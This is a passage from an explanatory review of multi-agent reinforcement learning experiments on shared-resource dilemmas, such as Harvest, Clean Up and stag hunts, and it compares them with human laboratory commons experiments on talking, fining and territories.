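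| Map | Access to each region | What happened to the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | One opening | Led at first, but others caught up |
| Single entrance, unequal regions | One opening, with apples packed more densely in one region | Kept its lead |
| Several entrances | Two additional openings | No lasting advantage |
| No inner walls | Open on all sides | No lasting advantage |

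The agents' rewards were more unequal on the maps where one agent could block a region's only entrance. Three of the maps had the same number of apples in the same places and differed only in their walls, which makes it easier to attribute the difference in inequality to the walls. All twelve agents had the same abilities, and the early leader, defined here as the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes, was whichever happened to learn first how to keep the others out. That agent's lead lasted only where one region was also richer than the rest.

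People playing a similar game in a laboratory have also divided the resource into territories, as lobster fishers do at sea, so this result is not unique to the simulation. But the simulated walls make territory easier to defend. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the test collection, describes a walled Harvest map on which newcomers must pass through a narrow corridor where an agent already inside can easily hit them.

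### When tagging pays

Perolat and colleagues estimated the incentives by mixing agents that tag with agents that do not and plotting their average rewards as a Schelling diagram. Late in training, after 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mixture. Tagging was therefore dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag.

That equilibrium did not give the group its highest average reward, which came with seven non-taggers and five taggers. One of the study's reviewers thought the peak looked closer to six non-taggers, but either reading puts it at a mixture. Some tagging protected the apples, but average reward was lower when all twelve agents tagged.

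It is hard to say which behavior counts as cooperation here. If cooperating means not tagging, the group did best with five defectors. Once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional agent that gave up tagging raised the rewards of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is plausibly because that agent no longer threatened the agents holding territory, but also no longer removed anyone from the crowded rest of the map. Earlier in training, after 500 episodes, one more non-tagger had lowered everyone's reward.

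Like the payoff tables for Gathering, the diagram compares only two kinds of policy. An agent that tagged others only when they were about to strip a patch might have earned more than either kind or helped the group more.

### What the designers supplied

Perolat and colleagues write that the agents overcame the tragedy of the commons by reducing the number of active harvesters below what the orchard could support, and add that "this outcome was not assumed". This is right in the sense that nobody programmed an agent to hold a territory or rewarded it for hitting a rival, and the recovery did not appear without the beam. The agents had to learn what they could do to each other over time, which a modeler who writes strategies by hand decides in advance.

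The designers gave the agents a beam that removed any harvester it hit for 25 steps, which automatically reduced picking. The agents had no way to offer each other apples, agree on a limit or complain about a neighbor, so shooting was by far the most direct way to influence each other's harvests. The study did not report how the recovery changed with a longer or shorter removal, or with a penalty for firing.

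In earlier experiments with people, players could instead pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argue that removal is more realistic because it affects what happens in the game, not only the scores. NIPS accepted the study in 2017 and published its three reviews. One reviewer asked why removal should count as more realistic when it simply creates different incentives, and wanted to see how learning would change if players received penalties instead.

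*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives a partial answer. It used a version of Harvest with the same fines as Hughes and colleagues' beam, 1 for the shooter and 50 for the target. A fine doesn't remove anyone from the orchard, so it protects the apples only if the target learns to behave differently. Some agents were also penalized for earning more or less than others. These agents fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting, and seven of them had an average combined return of −1,935 per episode. If they had collected no apples, it would have taken about 38 hits to lose that much. The comparison shows that more fighting need not mean a better harvest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fine, because these agents had different motives as well as a different beam.

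One reviewer also asked for the source code and the number of runs averaged in the training curves, and suspected that a much simpler learner would have been enough for the task. The request for code was reasonable, because the written description gives the beam's length as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another. The same reviewer objected to a closing suggestion that simple adaptation and the structure of the resource might matter more for people than researchers had appreciated. The published ending is more modest, proposing that trial and error "may sometimes be sufficient" to manage a commons.

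Later attempts to repeat the recovery have had mixed results. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original course of events with deep Q-networks, though in a single run. When they switched to proximal policy optimization, a now more common method that learns only from an agent's latest play, the agents began overpicking and did not recover under any setting tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once all the agents are greedy, their recent experience contains nothing better to learn from. Deep Q-networks also store older experience, which may help them recover.

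That cannot be the whole explanation. *Gossip Agents* also used deep Q-networks and a time-out beam, with ten agents, but its baseline never recovered. Averaged over ten runs, reward per agent peaked near 67 and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from roughly 480 to 260. The runs continued well past the point where the 2017 agents had begun to recover. These agents could see only five squares in each direction, so they may have had fewer chances to find a target. Every learner mentioned here has shown the collapse, but not all have recovered through conflict. Greedy overpicking therefore seems to come from the incentives, while recovery depends much more on the details of the experiment.

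### Exclusion or governance

A community that governs a commons decides who may use it and how much each user may take, finds out who has broken the rules, and penalizes offenders. The agents in the 2017 study managed only to control who used the resource, and they did so by force. An agent could be hit whenever it was within range of a beam, regardless of how much it had taken.

Each agent saw itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it could not tell its rivals apart. Like the agents in Gathering, it also had no memory of earlier steps, so an agent that had just stripped a patch looked the same as one that had spared it. Tagging could still discourage overpicking if an agent happened to be shot after doing it, but the agents could not track offenders or punish repeat offenses more heavily. The recovery is therefore not evidence that these agents learned to monitor and sanction each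 other.

*Gossip Agents*, which gives its agents reputations to get a different result, says that ordinary Harvest becomes sustainable through exclusion, "not through voluntary restraint". Caftory and colleagues say that in the same final phase agents adopt more sustainable ways of harvesting. The first description fits the evidence from the open map better, because harvests recovered as peace declined and agents without a beam kept running out of apples.

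Agents do learn restraint, but after exclusion. The lone agent on the small map learned to spare apples, and so did the armed agent inside its territory. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports the same order on a walled map. Agents first learn to shoot invaders coming down the corridor. Once they can count on keeping future apples for themselves, they stop overpicking. The walls turn one hard group problem into several easier single-agent problems.

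Sharing a territory is harder than holding one alone. Melting Pot includes a map whose rooms have two entrances, so two agents have to guard a room together and rely on each other not to overpick it. Melting Pot reports that it was very difficult to get the best learning agents of the time to do this. To create partners for testing, the researchers trained some agents with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each of these agents guarded one door and picked on one side, because the line in effect divided the shared room into two private ones. Guo and colleagues include this map in SocialJax along with the open and single-entrance versions.

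Excluding outsiders can also be part of governing a commons when the people inside hold it jointly. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates groups that share a renewable resource and protect it together. Agents that limit their harvests can survive alongside agents that do not, or even outcompete them, as long as institutions manage the common property and its boundaries. The boundary in that model protects a group whose members also limit their own harvests, while in the 2017 experiment it protected a single agent from the other eleven.

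## Tests of whether the conflict comes from incentives or from learning

The Harvest experiments suggest that incentives caused the overpicking, but they differed from one another in several ways at once. A clearer test changes only the agents' rewards or only their training. If the agents start to cooperate when their rewards change, their incentives probably caused the conflict. If a change in training is enough to make them cooperate, they had previously failed to learn a better strategy that was already available.

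### Sharing rewards until cooperation pays

Willis and colleagues changed the rewards. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each agent keeps a fraction s of what it earns and gives the rest in equal parts to the other n − 1 agents. If agent i earns Rᵢ in an episode, it ends up with

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × ΣRⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other agents. At s = 1 nobody shares, and the agents are ordinary independent learners. At s = 1/n every agent gets an equal part of everything the group earns. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which each agent still does better by cooperating, so a high level means that a little sharing is enough.

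In the earlier example of five farmers and a ditch, a farmer who spends a day clearing loses 1 overall and gives each of the four neighbors 2. With reward exchange, each farmer keeps a share s of their own earnings, so that farmer bears only s of the loss and receives (1 − s)/4 of each neighbor's gain. The day is then worth −s + 2(1 − s) to the farmer, which is positive, and so a reason to work, when s is below 2/3.

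Nobody can read the level of a simulated world off a table like that, so Willis and colleagues trained agents at a series of weightings. At a weighting of 5:2, a point of an agent's own reward counts two and a half times as much to it as a point earned by any one co-player. If s is the share of its own reward that each of seven agents keeps, then s ÷ [(1 − s)/6] = 2.5, which gives 8.5s = 2.5 and s of about 0.29. Each agent keeps about 29 percent of its reward and gives just under 12 percent to each of the other six.

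Willis and colleagues began training with a single agent and added the others one at a time, with each learning for its own reward. They then introduced reward sharing and increased it in steps. They started from selfish policies because agents can remain stuck in selfish play even when cooperation has become a better option. If all the training runs switch to cooperation anyway, selfish play is probably no longer stable at that level of sharing. The agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and had separate networks. Unlike the 2017 agents, they also had some memory of earlier steps.

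### Where the harvest collapsed

In Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot version of Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents.

In a simplified calculation, whether a selfish agent should take an apple depends on the size of the group. Suppose that taking an apple now deprives the group of L later apples, which its n agents would have divided evenly. The agent that takes it gains 1 and loses L/n. If L is 4.5, an agent in a group of four loses 1.125 and should leave the apple, while an agent in a group of five loses 0.9 and should take it. Sharing reduces the taker's gain to s but leaves its loss at L/n, because the group already bears the loss equally. With seven agents and the same L, a selfish agent should leave the apple if s is below 4.5/7, or about 0.64.

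The experiment needed much more sharing than that:

| Own reward : each co-player's reward | s | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

This is probably because L depends on what the other agents do. If they are restrained, an apple left on the tree survives and helps more apples grow, but if they are greedy, one of them soon eats it, so leaving it saves little. A group may therefore need more sharing to stop overpicking than it would have needed to prevent it.

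A second set of runs supports this. Willis and colleagues took policies trained alone and put them together in groups of seven. The agents did not settle into cooperation without sharing, but they did so, more slowly, with slightly less sharing than the measured level. The runs without sharing are good evidence that incentives matter, because an agent alone in the orchard learns to keep the apples growing, and these agents stopped doing so once other agents were present.

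Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33 and that of Clean Up between 0.25 and 0.29. This difference depends on their choice of significance cutoff. In Clean Up, the comparison between s = 0.29 and the best result gave a p-value of 0.06, so they ruled out 0.29 under their cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both worlds would have had the same level.

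In one recorded run of Clean Up, three of the selfish agents cleared the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full time and got its reward only from its share of the apples the others picked. The selfish agents had already learned to clean but did too little of it, as one would expect if the incentives were the problem.

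The results concern overpicking and neglected cleaning more than attacks. Willis and colleagues describe changes to episode length and image size, but none to Melting Pot's standard actions, which include a beam for zapping other agents. The agents could therefore presumably zap each other throughout, but the analysis compares total rewards without isolating the beam's effect. It does not show whether sharing rewards would make agents stop zapping each other.

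Even when seven agents in Commons Harvest shared all their rewards equally, together they earned less than one agent had earned alone. All seven would have earned more if one had done the picking while the other six stood in an empty corner. Equal sharing had removed any conflict of interest, so the shortfall was a failure to coordinate. Incentives explain why the harvest collapsed, but not why the group still did worse than a single agent after it recovered.

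### Two dilemmas in appearance only

Willis and colleagues tested a third world, Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents choose among four colors of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among the other four. Eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms and can be used as punishment. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow.

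Sharing rewards slightly reduced the group's total, even though selfish agents seem to have an incentive to eat red mushrooms and the group seems likely to do better if they eat green or blue ones. In a social dilemma, the total should also rise with every additional cooperator, but the group earned most when one agent followed the policy labeled as defecting.

The explanation is that green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent. Suppose each mushroom eaten leads to k more of its color, and the five agents eat equal shares of the new ones. An agent that eats a red mushroom earns 1 + 0.2k, because it eats a fifth of the new ones. An agent that eats a green mushroom earns 0.4 + 0.4k, because it gets 0.4 from every green mushroom, no matter who eats it. Green is therefore better when k is greater than 3.

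Agents that trained in a group of five from the start did not learn this. They ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and ended with low rewards, although each would have earned more by switching to green ones. The benefit of eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later, when other agents eat the new ones, and PPO failed to connect the two. Agents that began alone and gained companions gradually did learn it. A lone agent gets 2 immediately from a green mushroom and only 1 from a red one, so these agents learned to eat green ones early and continued as the immediate payoff shrank. Without this comparison, the first group's failure to learn would have looked like selfishness.

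Sharing rewards did help in the mushroom world of SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues. The average return rose from 232 when agents learned only from their own rewards to 415 when each co-player's reward counted half as much as an agent's own. This world has different growth rules and makes agents pause to digest after eating, so it may be a real dilemma. But sharing would also help agents that were only shortsighted. When agents share all rewards, a green mushroom is worth twice as much as a red one at the moment of eating, so no agent has to discover the delayed benefit. A gain from sharing therefore doesn't prove that the agents had conflicting interests.

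Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, found a similar problem in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. Its designers presented it as a social dilemma, but at the default settings the outcome barely changed even when investors cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental scores. Duque and colleagues proved that a simplified version is a dilemma only if the spending is moderately effective. If it is less effective, it wastes money even for the group, and if it is more effective, each company has a selfish reason to pay. In the full simulation, the researchers had to make the spending 70 times as effective before the companies faced something like a dilemma.

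### Eight stag hunts with the same rewards

Yasir and colleagues kept the rewards fixed across eight versions of a stag hunt and varied the environment. In every version, a joint catch gives each agent 25 and a plant gives only 2. The versions combine three choices: whether the agents start in fixed corners or at random, whether the stag starts in the center or at random, and whether it walks toward the nearest agent or wanders randomly. The agents failed to learn to hunt together in three of the four versions with a wandering stag.

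To test whether hunting was possible in those three, Yasir and colleagues trained agents with a two-stage curriculum. For the first 500 rounds, they gave no reward for plants and subtracted half a point per step, so only hunting was worthwhile. Then they restored the original rewards for another 500 rounds. The agents went on to earn much more than they could have by foraging. Good hunting policies therefore existed, and agents kept them under the rewards that had previously led to foraging.

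The researchers then paired these hunters with the earlier foragers and averaged the results over 5,000 episodes. The table gives the first agent's payoffs. The last column, calculated from these payoffs, shows how likely it must be that the partner is a hunter before hunting becomes the better choice.

| Starting positions | Both hunt | Hunts with a forager | Forages with a hunter | Both forage | Chance of a hunting partner needed |
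|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Agents and stag random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three sets of payoffs form a Stag Hunt, and the table shows that hunting is worthwhile even with little trust in the partner. Hunting is risk-dominant by the usual definition, because with these payoffs it pays more against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage. Yasir and colleagues, however, call foraging the risk-dominant outcome.

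Yasir and colleagues tested whether better settings would solve the problem by searching for them in each of the three worlds, then training with the best ones they found for 12,000 rounds instead of 1,000. The agents still foraged, so short training is an unlikely cause. But the search was limited, with five trials to cover seven settings, including the learning rate, the discount factor and a bonus for trying varied actions.

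The most telling result is in the study's appendix. Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller to move both agents and maximize their combined reward, so neither distrust nor competing rewards could affect its choices. A joint hunt earns this controller 50 and two plants earn it 4, yet it failed in the same three worlds. Even in the easier worlds, its results varied widely between runs.

A single controller has no conflict of interest, so it probably picks plants because they stand still and are easy to find by chance, while catching a wandering stag requires two agents to reach the same square together. A learner that is still bad at this mostly gets the penalty for meeting the stag alone, and stops trying before it discovers the larger reward. The controller used the same basic method as the independent learners, so it probably also explored poorly.

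Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to greater complexity, meaning more randomness. This explanation only partly fits the results, because agents that started in fixed corners learned to hunt a wandering stag when it started in a random position but not when it started in the center, which is less random. Perhaps a random start sometimes put the stag close enough for an early lucky catch. The experiments still show how agents can settle for a poor outcome when they have little to fear and nothing to gain from betraying each other.

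### Keeping the rewards and changing how agents learn

A learning-aware agent, unlike an independent learner, takes into account that other agents are learning and that its own actions affect what they learn. For example, if it stops leaving apples unpicked near a greedy neighbor, the neighbor may learn that greed is less rewarding.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why the way agents learn could matter even though the payoffs stay the same. Most games of this kind have infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad. In an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is stable, but so is mutual tit-for-tat, which gives both players a higher payoff. A learner therefore has to reach a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

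One method trains agents that remember a long series of episodes, during which the other agents update their policies. It credits each action with its effect on later episodes as well as the current one. Each of the other agents learns from a batch of many episodes played in parallel, so a single action changes that agent's behavior only slightly, and the method adds up these small effects. It doesn't require access to the other agents' policies or learning rules. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in a sequential dilemma adapted from Melting Pot.

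Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, used a simpler rule on Commons Harvest itself. An agent's advantage, A, measures how much better an action turned out for it than its average prospects at that point. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. With two agents, Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ) × A²ₜ,

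where the sum covers all earlier steps k and β sets the weight of the new term. If things have gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive and the agent becomes more likely to do things that benefit agent 2. If they have gone badly, it becomes less likely to. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced something close to tit-for-tat.

Groups of five trained agents played Commons Harvest with two exploiters that harvested greedily. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63. Ordinary PPO agents scored 0.94, and PPO agents that learned from the group's summed reward scored 0.39. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what the method can achieve more than what it usually achieves.

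The learned behavior depended on β. At β = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes, zapped anyone who approached, and picked with moderate restraint. At β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the bushes in turn and ate only some of the apples on each. These agents earned the most when everyone behaved that way, but greedy visitors took advantage of them. The agents that guarded their bushes scored best in the tests.

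Here, better learning reduced overpicking but did not remove conflict, since the most successful policy still used the beam to keep rivals out. Zapping was a useful defense in groups that included exploiters, and capable learners adopted it. This is some evidence that exclusion in Harvest is not just a product of the 2017 learners.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues also proved that their rule preserves Nash equilibria, because its extra term is zero at equilibrium. Advantage Alignment can therefore affect which equilibrium agents reach, but it does not remove bad ones.

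The comparison with PPO isn't perfectly controlled. The rule uses the other agents' advantages, estimated from those agents' rewards, so the learner has information that an independent learner does not. The agents also trained in groups where five of the seven ran the same policy, which may have made it easier for them to settle on a common way of harvesting.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues identified another reason for caution, which is that early in training an agent's estimate of its prospects lags behind its improving play, so its actions tend to turn out better than it expected. The sum in the formula is then positive on average, and the agent gives weight to everyone else's advantages much as it would if they shared rewards. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but it may be enough to keep agents out of a bad equilibrium at the start. For a while, then, Advantage Alignment trains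 agents almost as if their rewards had changed, even though it doesn't change them.

In the adjusted InvestESG, Advantage Alignment produced the greatest total wealth even though its companies spent the least on reducing climate risk. PPO companies with no environmental incentive spent more than was useful and timed it badly. If selfishness had been the main problem, they should have spent too little. Advantage Alignment's gain therefore seems to have come largely from coordination. PPO agents that learned from the group's summed reward also failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because each agent could no longer tell which of its actions had helped.

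Large language models, like small networks, can learn to play selfishly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training consistently led to greedy play in social dilemmas, and applies Advantage Alignment as a remedy. Work from 2026, described earlier, found that agents with unchanged rewards cooperated when they trained against varied co-players or learned at different speeds. Independent learning therefore often leads to selfish outcomes, but not always.

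### Do the patterns survive in other versions?

Guo and colleagues rebuilt the Harvest maps and Clean Up with new layouts and simpler observations. The table shows the average return as agents give more weight to each co-player's reward, from none to as much as they give their own.

| World | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
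| Harvest, one entrance per room | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, two entrances per room | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

The first column reproduces the collapse on all three Harvest maps, but not the recovery through exclusion. Selfish agents did barely better in rooms they could have defended with their beam than on the open map. In earlier work on walled maps, agents learned to shoot intruders and then stopped overpicking. Caftory and colleagues had also found that PPO agents didn't recover from the collapse where deep Q-networks did. The fighting that led to recovery in the original Harvest experiment seems much harder to reproduce than the overpicking.

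Once agents shared a little, at a weight of 0.25, the return nearly tripled on the map with single entrances but hardly changed on the open one. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the rooms. On the open map, a single greedy agent can ruin the harvest for everyone by taking the last apple in each patch, whereas on the walled map, an agent that has stripped one room has to find its way into the other before it can do more damage.

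The amount of sharing needed also differs from Willis and colleagues' estimate. A weight of 0.5 in a group of seven corresponds to s = 0.25. At that level, Willis and colleagues' agents had fully recovered, but Guo and colleagues' agents on the open map had reached only about two thirds of their best return. The measured self-interest level therefore depends on the map and the training as well as the game's incentives.

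Clean Up gives closer agreement, with the best return at the same s = 0.25. But the zero in the first column probably reflects a learning failure as well as an incentive problem. In this version at least three agents have to clean before any apples grow, so an agent that cleans alone gets nothing and has no reason to try again. Willis and colleagues avoided this by teaching each agent to clean before it met the others. Those agents kept cleaning some of the time even when selfish, so a river that nobody ever cleans is poor evidence of how strong the temptation to free-ride is.

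The two groups also disagree about the incentives in open Harvest. In Willis and colleagues' Schelling diagram, an agent gets more reward by defecting, however many others cooperate. In Guo and colleagues' diagram, an agent gets more reward by defecting when some others defect, but by cooperating when everyone else cooperates. If Guo and colleagues are right, full cooperation would be stable once agents reached it, and the collapse would be due more to how training unfolded. The diagrams compare different sets of policies, so both could be accurate. Training a new selfish agent alongside six cooperators whose policies are held fixed would help settle the question.

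Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, came to a different conclusion. They classify Harvest as a world where every agent has an incentive to harvest sustainably, and selfish PPO agents did about as well there as agents that also valued others' rewards. In Clean Up, the selfish agents did worst. But they trained groups of five for at most a million steps, or about 1,000 Harvest episodes, and reported the best point in training. In the 2017 experiment, the decline began only after about 900 episodes. Xiang and colleagues may therefore have measured their agents before the collapse, and reporting the best point would have hidden any collapse that had begun.

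Changing the co-players can also reverse which policy looks best. The rotating harvesters did well among themselves and badly with exploiters. *Melting Pot 2.0* tests agents with unfamiliar partners on the map with two entrances per room. Some partners zap other players but harvest sustainably, and some never zap but overpick. An agent does well not to zap a partner that harvests sustainably, but it will lose the apples if it lets an overpicker into the room, even one that never zaps. How often an agent zaps is therefore a poor measure of how cooperative it is.

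### Which conflicts the incentives explain

Overpicking in a crowded, open Harvest is the best-supported case of competition driven by incentives. It appears with different learners and in separate implementations, gets worse as more agents share the orchard, and disappears when agents have enough stake in each other's rewards. Agents that learned well alone also failed to sustain the harvest together. The success of Advantage Alignment is consistent with this explanation, because agents with a real incentive to overpick can still find ways of responding to each other that make restraint worthwhile.

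Neglected cleaning in Clean Up also passes, provided the agents know how to clean. If they never discovered that cleaning makes apples grow, their failure to do it is a learning failure, whatever temptation they would have faced later. The red-mushroom diet is also a learning failure, because each agent could have gained by changing its own behavior. So is the foraging in the three stag hunts, where even a controller with no conflict of interest made the same mistake.

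The cause of tagging remains the least certain. The bush guards show that agents trained by a quite different method still find tagging useful, which favors an explanation based on incentives. But selfish agents in SocialJax gained little from having a beam and defensible rooms, and none of these experiments varied only what an agent gives up by firing. Together they provide stronger evidence that scarcity gives agents a reason to overharvest than that it gives them a reason to attack.

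## What people do in laboratory commons

In Harvest, simulated agents deplete a shared orchard when each learns only from its own reward. If people facing similar incentives also overharvest, the collapse can't be just a result of how neural networks learn. Since the late 1980s, researchers have paid volunteers to share an artificial resource to see whether they would overharvest it. Unlike the agents, these volunteers could sometimes talk, make promises and agree on penalties for breaking them.

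### A pool that pays less as people use it more

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people who share a common-pool resource can keep an agreement that no outside authority enforces. Ostrom (1999) described the design and results in a review. In each round, eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between two markets. One market paid 5 cents per token. The other was the common pool, where each token returned 23 − 0.25X cents if the group invested X tokens in total, so the return per token fell as the group invested more.

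| Tokens the group puts in the pool | Return per token | Extra earnings compared with the outside market | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 cents | 324 cents | 100% |
| 64 | 7 cents | 128 cents | 40% |
| 72 | 5 cents | 0 | 0% |

The group earns the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but each player has a reason to add more. Suppose one player has put in five of the 36. Moving a sixth token into the pool earns that player 7.5 cents more and costs the other seven 7.75 cents between them. Players have a reason to keep adding tokens until all eight have invested 8 each, because a ninth would add only 4.75 cents, less than it earns outside the pool. This is the Nash equilibrium, with 64 tokens in the pool, whether players start with 10 tokens or 25.

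Games lasted 20 to 30 rounds. When players could neither talk nor fine each other, groups with 10 tokens per player earned 37 percent of the maximum extra earnings, close to the predicted 40 percent. Groups with 25 tokens per player earned −3 percent, slightly less than if nobody had used the pool.

The individual choices fit the theory less well, since players rarely invested the predicted 8 tokens. They tended to invest more until the return dropped sharply, cut back until it recovered, and then start again. Ostrom points out that game theory explains neither this cycle nor the gap between the two endowments. In 1997 Deadman produced both with artificial agents that followed hand-written rules of thumb, although the exact results depended on the rules. So people and programs can both overuse a commons by seeking higher returns through trial and error, without working out the equilibrium.

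### Talking, fining and choosing the fines

The experimenters then changed what players could do. The table gives Ostrom's results for groups with 25 tokens per player, where the overuse was worst. Yield means extra earnings as a share of the maximum, and costs are the fees players paid to fine others plus the fines themselves.

| What the group could do | Yield before costs | Yield after costs | Investments that broke the agreement |
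|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% | No agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other under rules set by the experimenters | 39% | Gain wiped out | No agreement |
| Talk once, then fine under those rules | 85% | 69% | Not reported |
| Agree on a plan and set their own fines (four groups) | 93% | Not reported separately | 4% |
| Same opportunity, but no such agreement (two groups) | 56% | Not reported separately | 42% |

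Players mostly kept their promises to hold back, although in theory talk should change nothing, because a player can make a promise and then invest as before. Groups with 10 tokens per player came close to the maximum when they could talk before every round, and players broke the agreement on only 19 of 368 occasions. They learned the group's total after each round but not who had invested what, so they could only complain about an unknown offender. Remarks such as "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got the offender to return to the agreement.

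In the fining experiments, players could see what each person had invested. After ten rounds, they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Selfish players in a game with a known end should never do this, but these players did it often, especially when the fee was low or the fine was large. They mainly fined people who had invested heavily. Some players who had been fined apparently took "blind revenge" on those who had invested little, whom they suspected of fining them.

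Fines raised the yield to 39 percent before costs, very close to what the theory predicts for selfish players who never fine anyone. The fines seem to have stopped the worst overuse without getting people to cooperate. They were much more productive when players had a single discussion beforehand. Even then, the yield after costs was only 7 percentage points higher than in groups that talked before every round and had no fines.

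Paying to fine another player is itself a dilemma. Suppose eight players have each invested nine tokens, for a total of 72, and one pays a 5-cent fee to fine another, who then withdraws one token for good. The return on each remaining token rises by a quarter of a cent, so everyone except the fined player gains 2.25 cents per round. The player who paid recovers the fee within three rounds, but the other six gain just as much without paying, which makes second-order free-riding tempting.

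The best results came from groups that held what Ostrom calls a constitutional convention. Players with experience of the earlier experiments decided whether to have fines, how large they should be and how much everyone should invest. Four of six groups reached an agreement and earned 93 percent of the maximum. They rarely broke the agreement, so they presumably had little to fine. The comparison with the two groups that did not agree is weaker evidence than it appears, because groups that can agree on fines may also be the ones that would have cooperated without them.

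### Harvesting in real time

The token game has no spatial layout, and overuse in one round does not damage the resource for the next. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, used a game much closer to Harvest. Five people moved around a 29-by-29 grid with the arrow keys and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appeared faster where more tokens remained. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens. A greedy group would collect little more than the initial 210, while a group that kept the field about half full until near the end could expect up to 665.

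Before some periods, players could exchange text messages. In some periods, they could fine another player at any time during the harvest, giving up one of their own tokens to take two from that player. The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups. Each group played three periods under one set of rules and three under another, and one set always allowed neither talking nor fining. Half the treatments put that set first and half put it last, so the experiment could also show what happened after players lost the ability to talk or fine.

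Groups that began without talking or fining emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Experience made them harvest more skillfully and conserve less, as it did with the agents in Harvest. This is good evidence that the collapse does not depend on reinforcement learning, because people who could see the whole problem and had already watched the field go bare still raced each other to the next token.

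Talking helped a great deal, adding about 92 tokens to a group's harvest, from a base of about 298, in a statistical model of all 198 periods. Many groups agreed that nobody would harvest for a set time, so the field could fill up first. The benefit lasted, since groups that had talked in the first three periods did not earn significantly less when they could no longer talk.

Fining without talking produced no measurable benefit. The model's estimate of the effect was about 4 tokens before costs, with a margin of error many times larger. When fining became available after three periods without it, groups' earnings fell. Groups imposed about three fines per period and each fine destroyed three tokens, so the fines alone can explain only a small drop.

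Janssen and colleagues suggest that a fine without words is unclear, because a player who loses two tokens can't tell whether the offense was harvesting too much, too fast or in the wrong place. The players' behavior supports this. Fined players slowed down afterward if the group could talk, but otherwise behaved like everyone else. Agents in Harvest are in a similar position when a rival shoots them, except that the beam also removes them from the field.

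In half of the periods that allowed fines, players did not fine anyone. Players who were fined retaliated 13 percent of the time in groups that could not talk and 9 percent of the time in groups that could. In a survey afterward, players from groups that could not talk named fear of retaliation as an important reason for not fining others. Players who could talk did not mention this fear, and said they fined people mainly for breaking agreements.

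Groups that could both talk and fine in the first three periods earned significantly less once they could do neither, and the drop occurred in the groups that had used fines. Groups that could only talk kept up their harvest. Janssen and colleagues conclude that fining seems to erode agreements. They may be right, but the experimenters did not decide which groups used their fines. A group whose members were already breaking their promises would have had more reason to fine people and would also have been more likely to stop cooperating later. With five or six groups per treatment, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

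### Dividing up the field

Some groups created territories by talking. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), players of a similar real-time game met face to face between rounds. The field stayed open to everyone throughout, and without discussion players depleted it quickly. After talking, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. In Harvest, agents held territories by force rather than by agreement.

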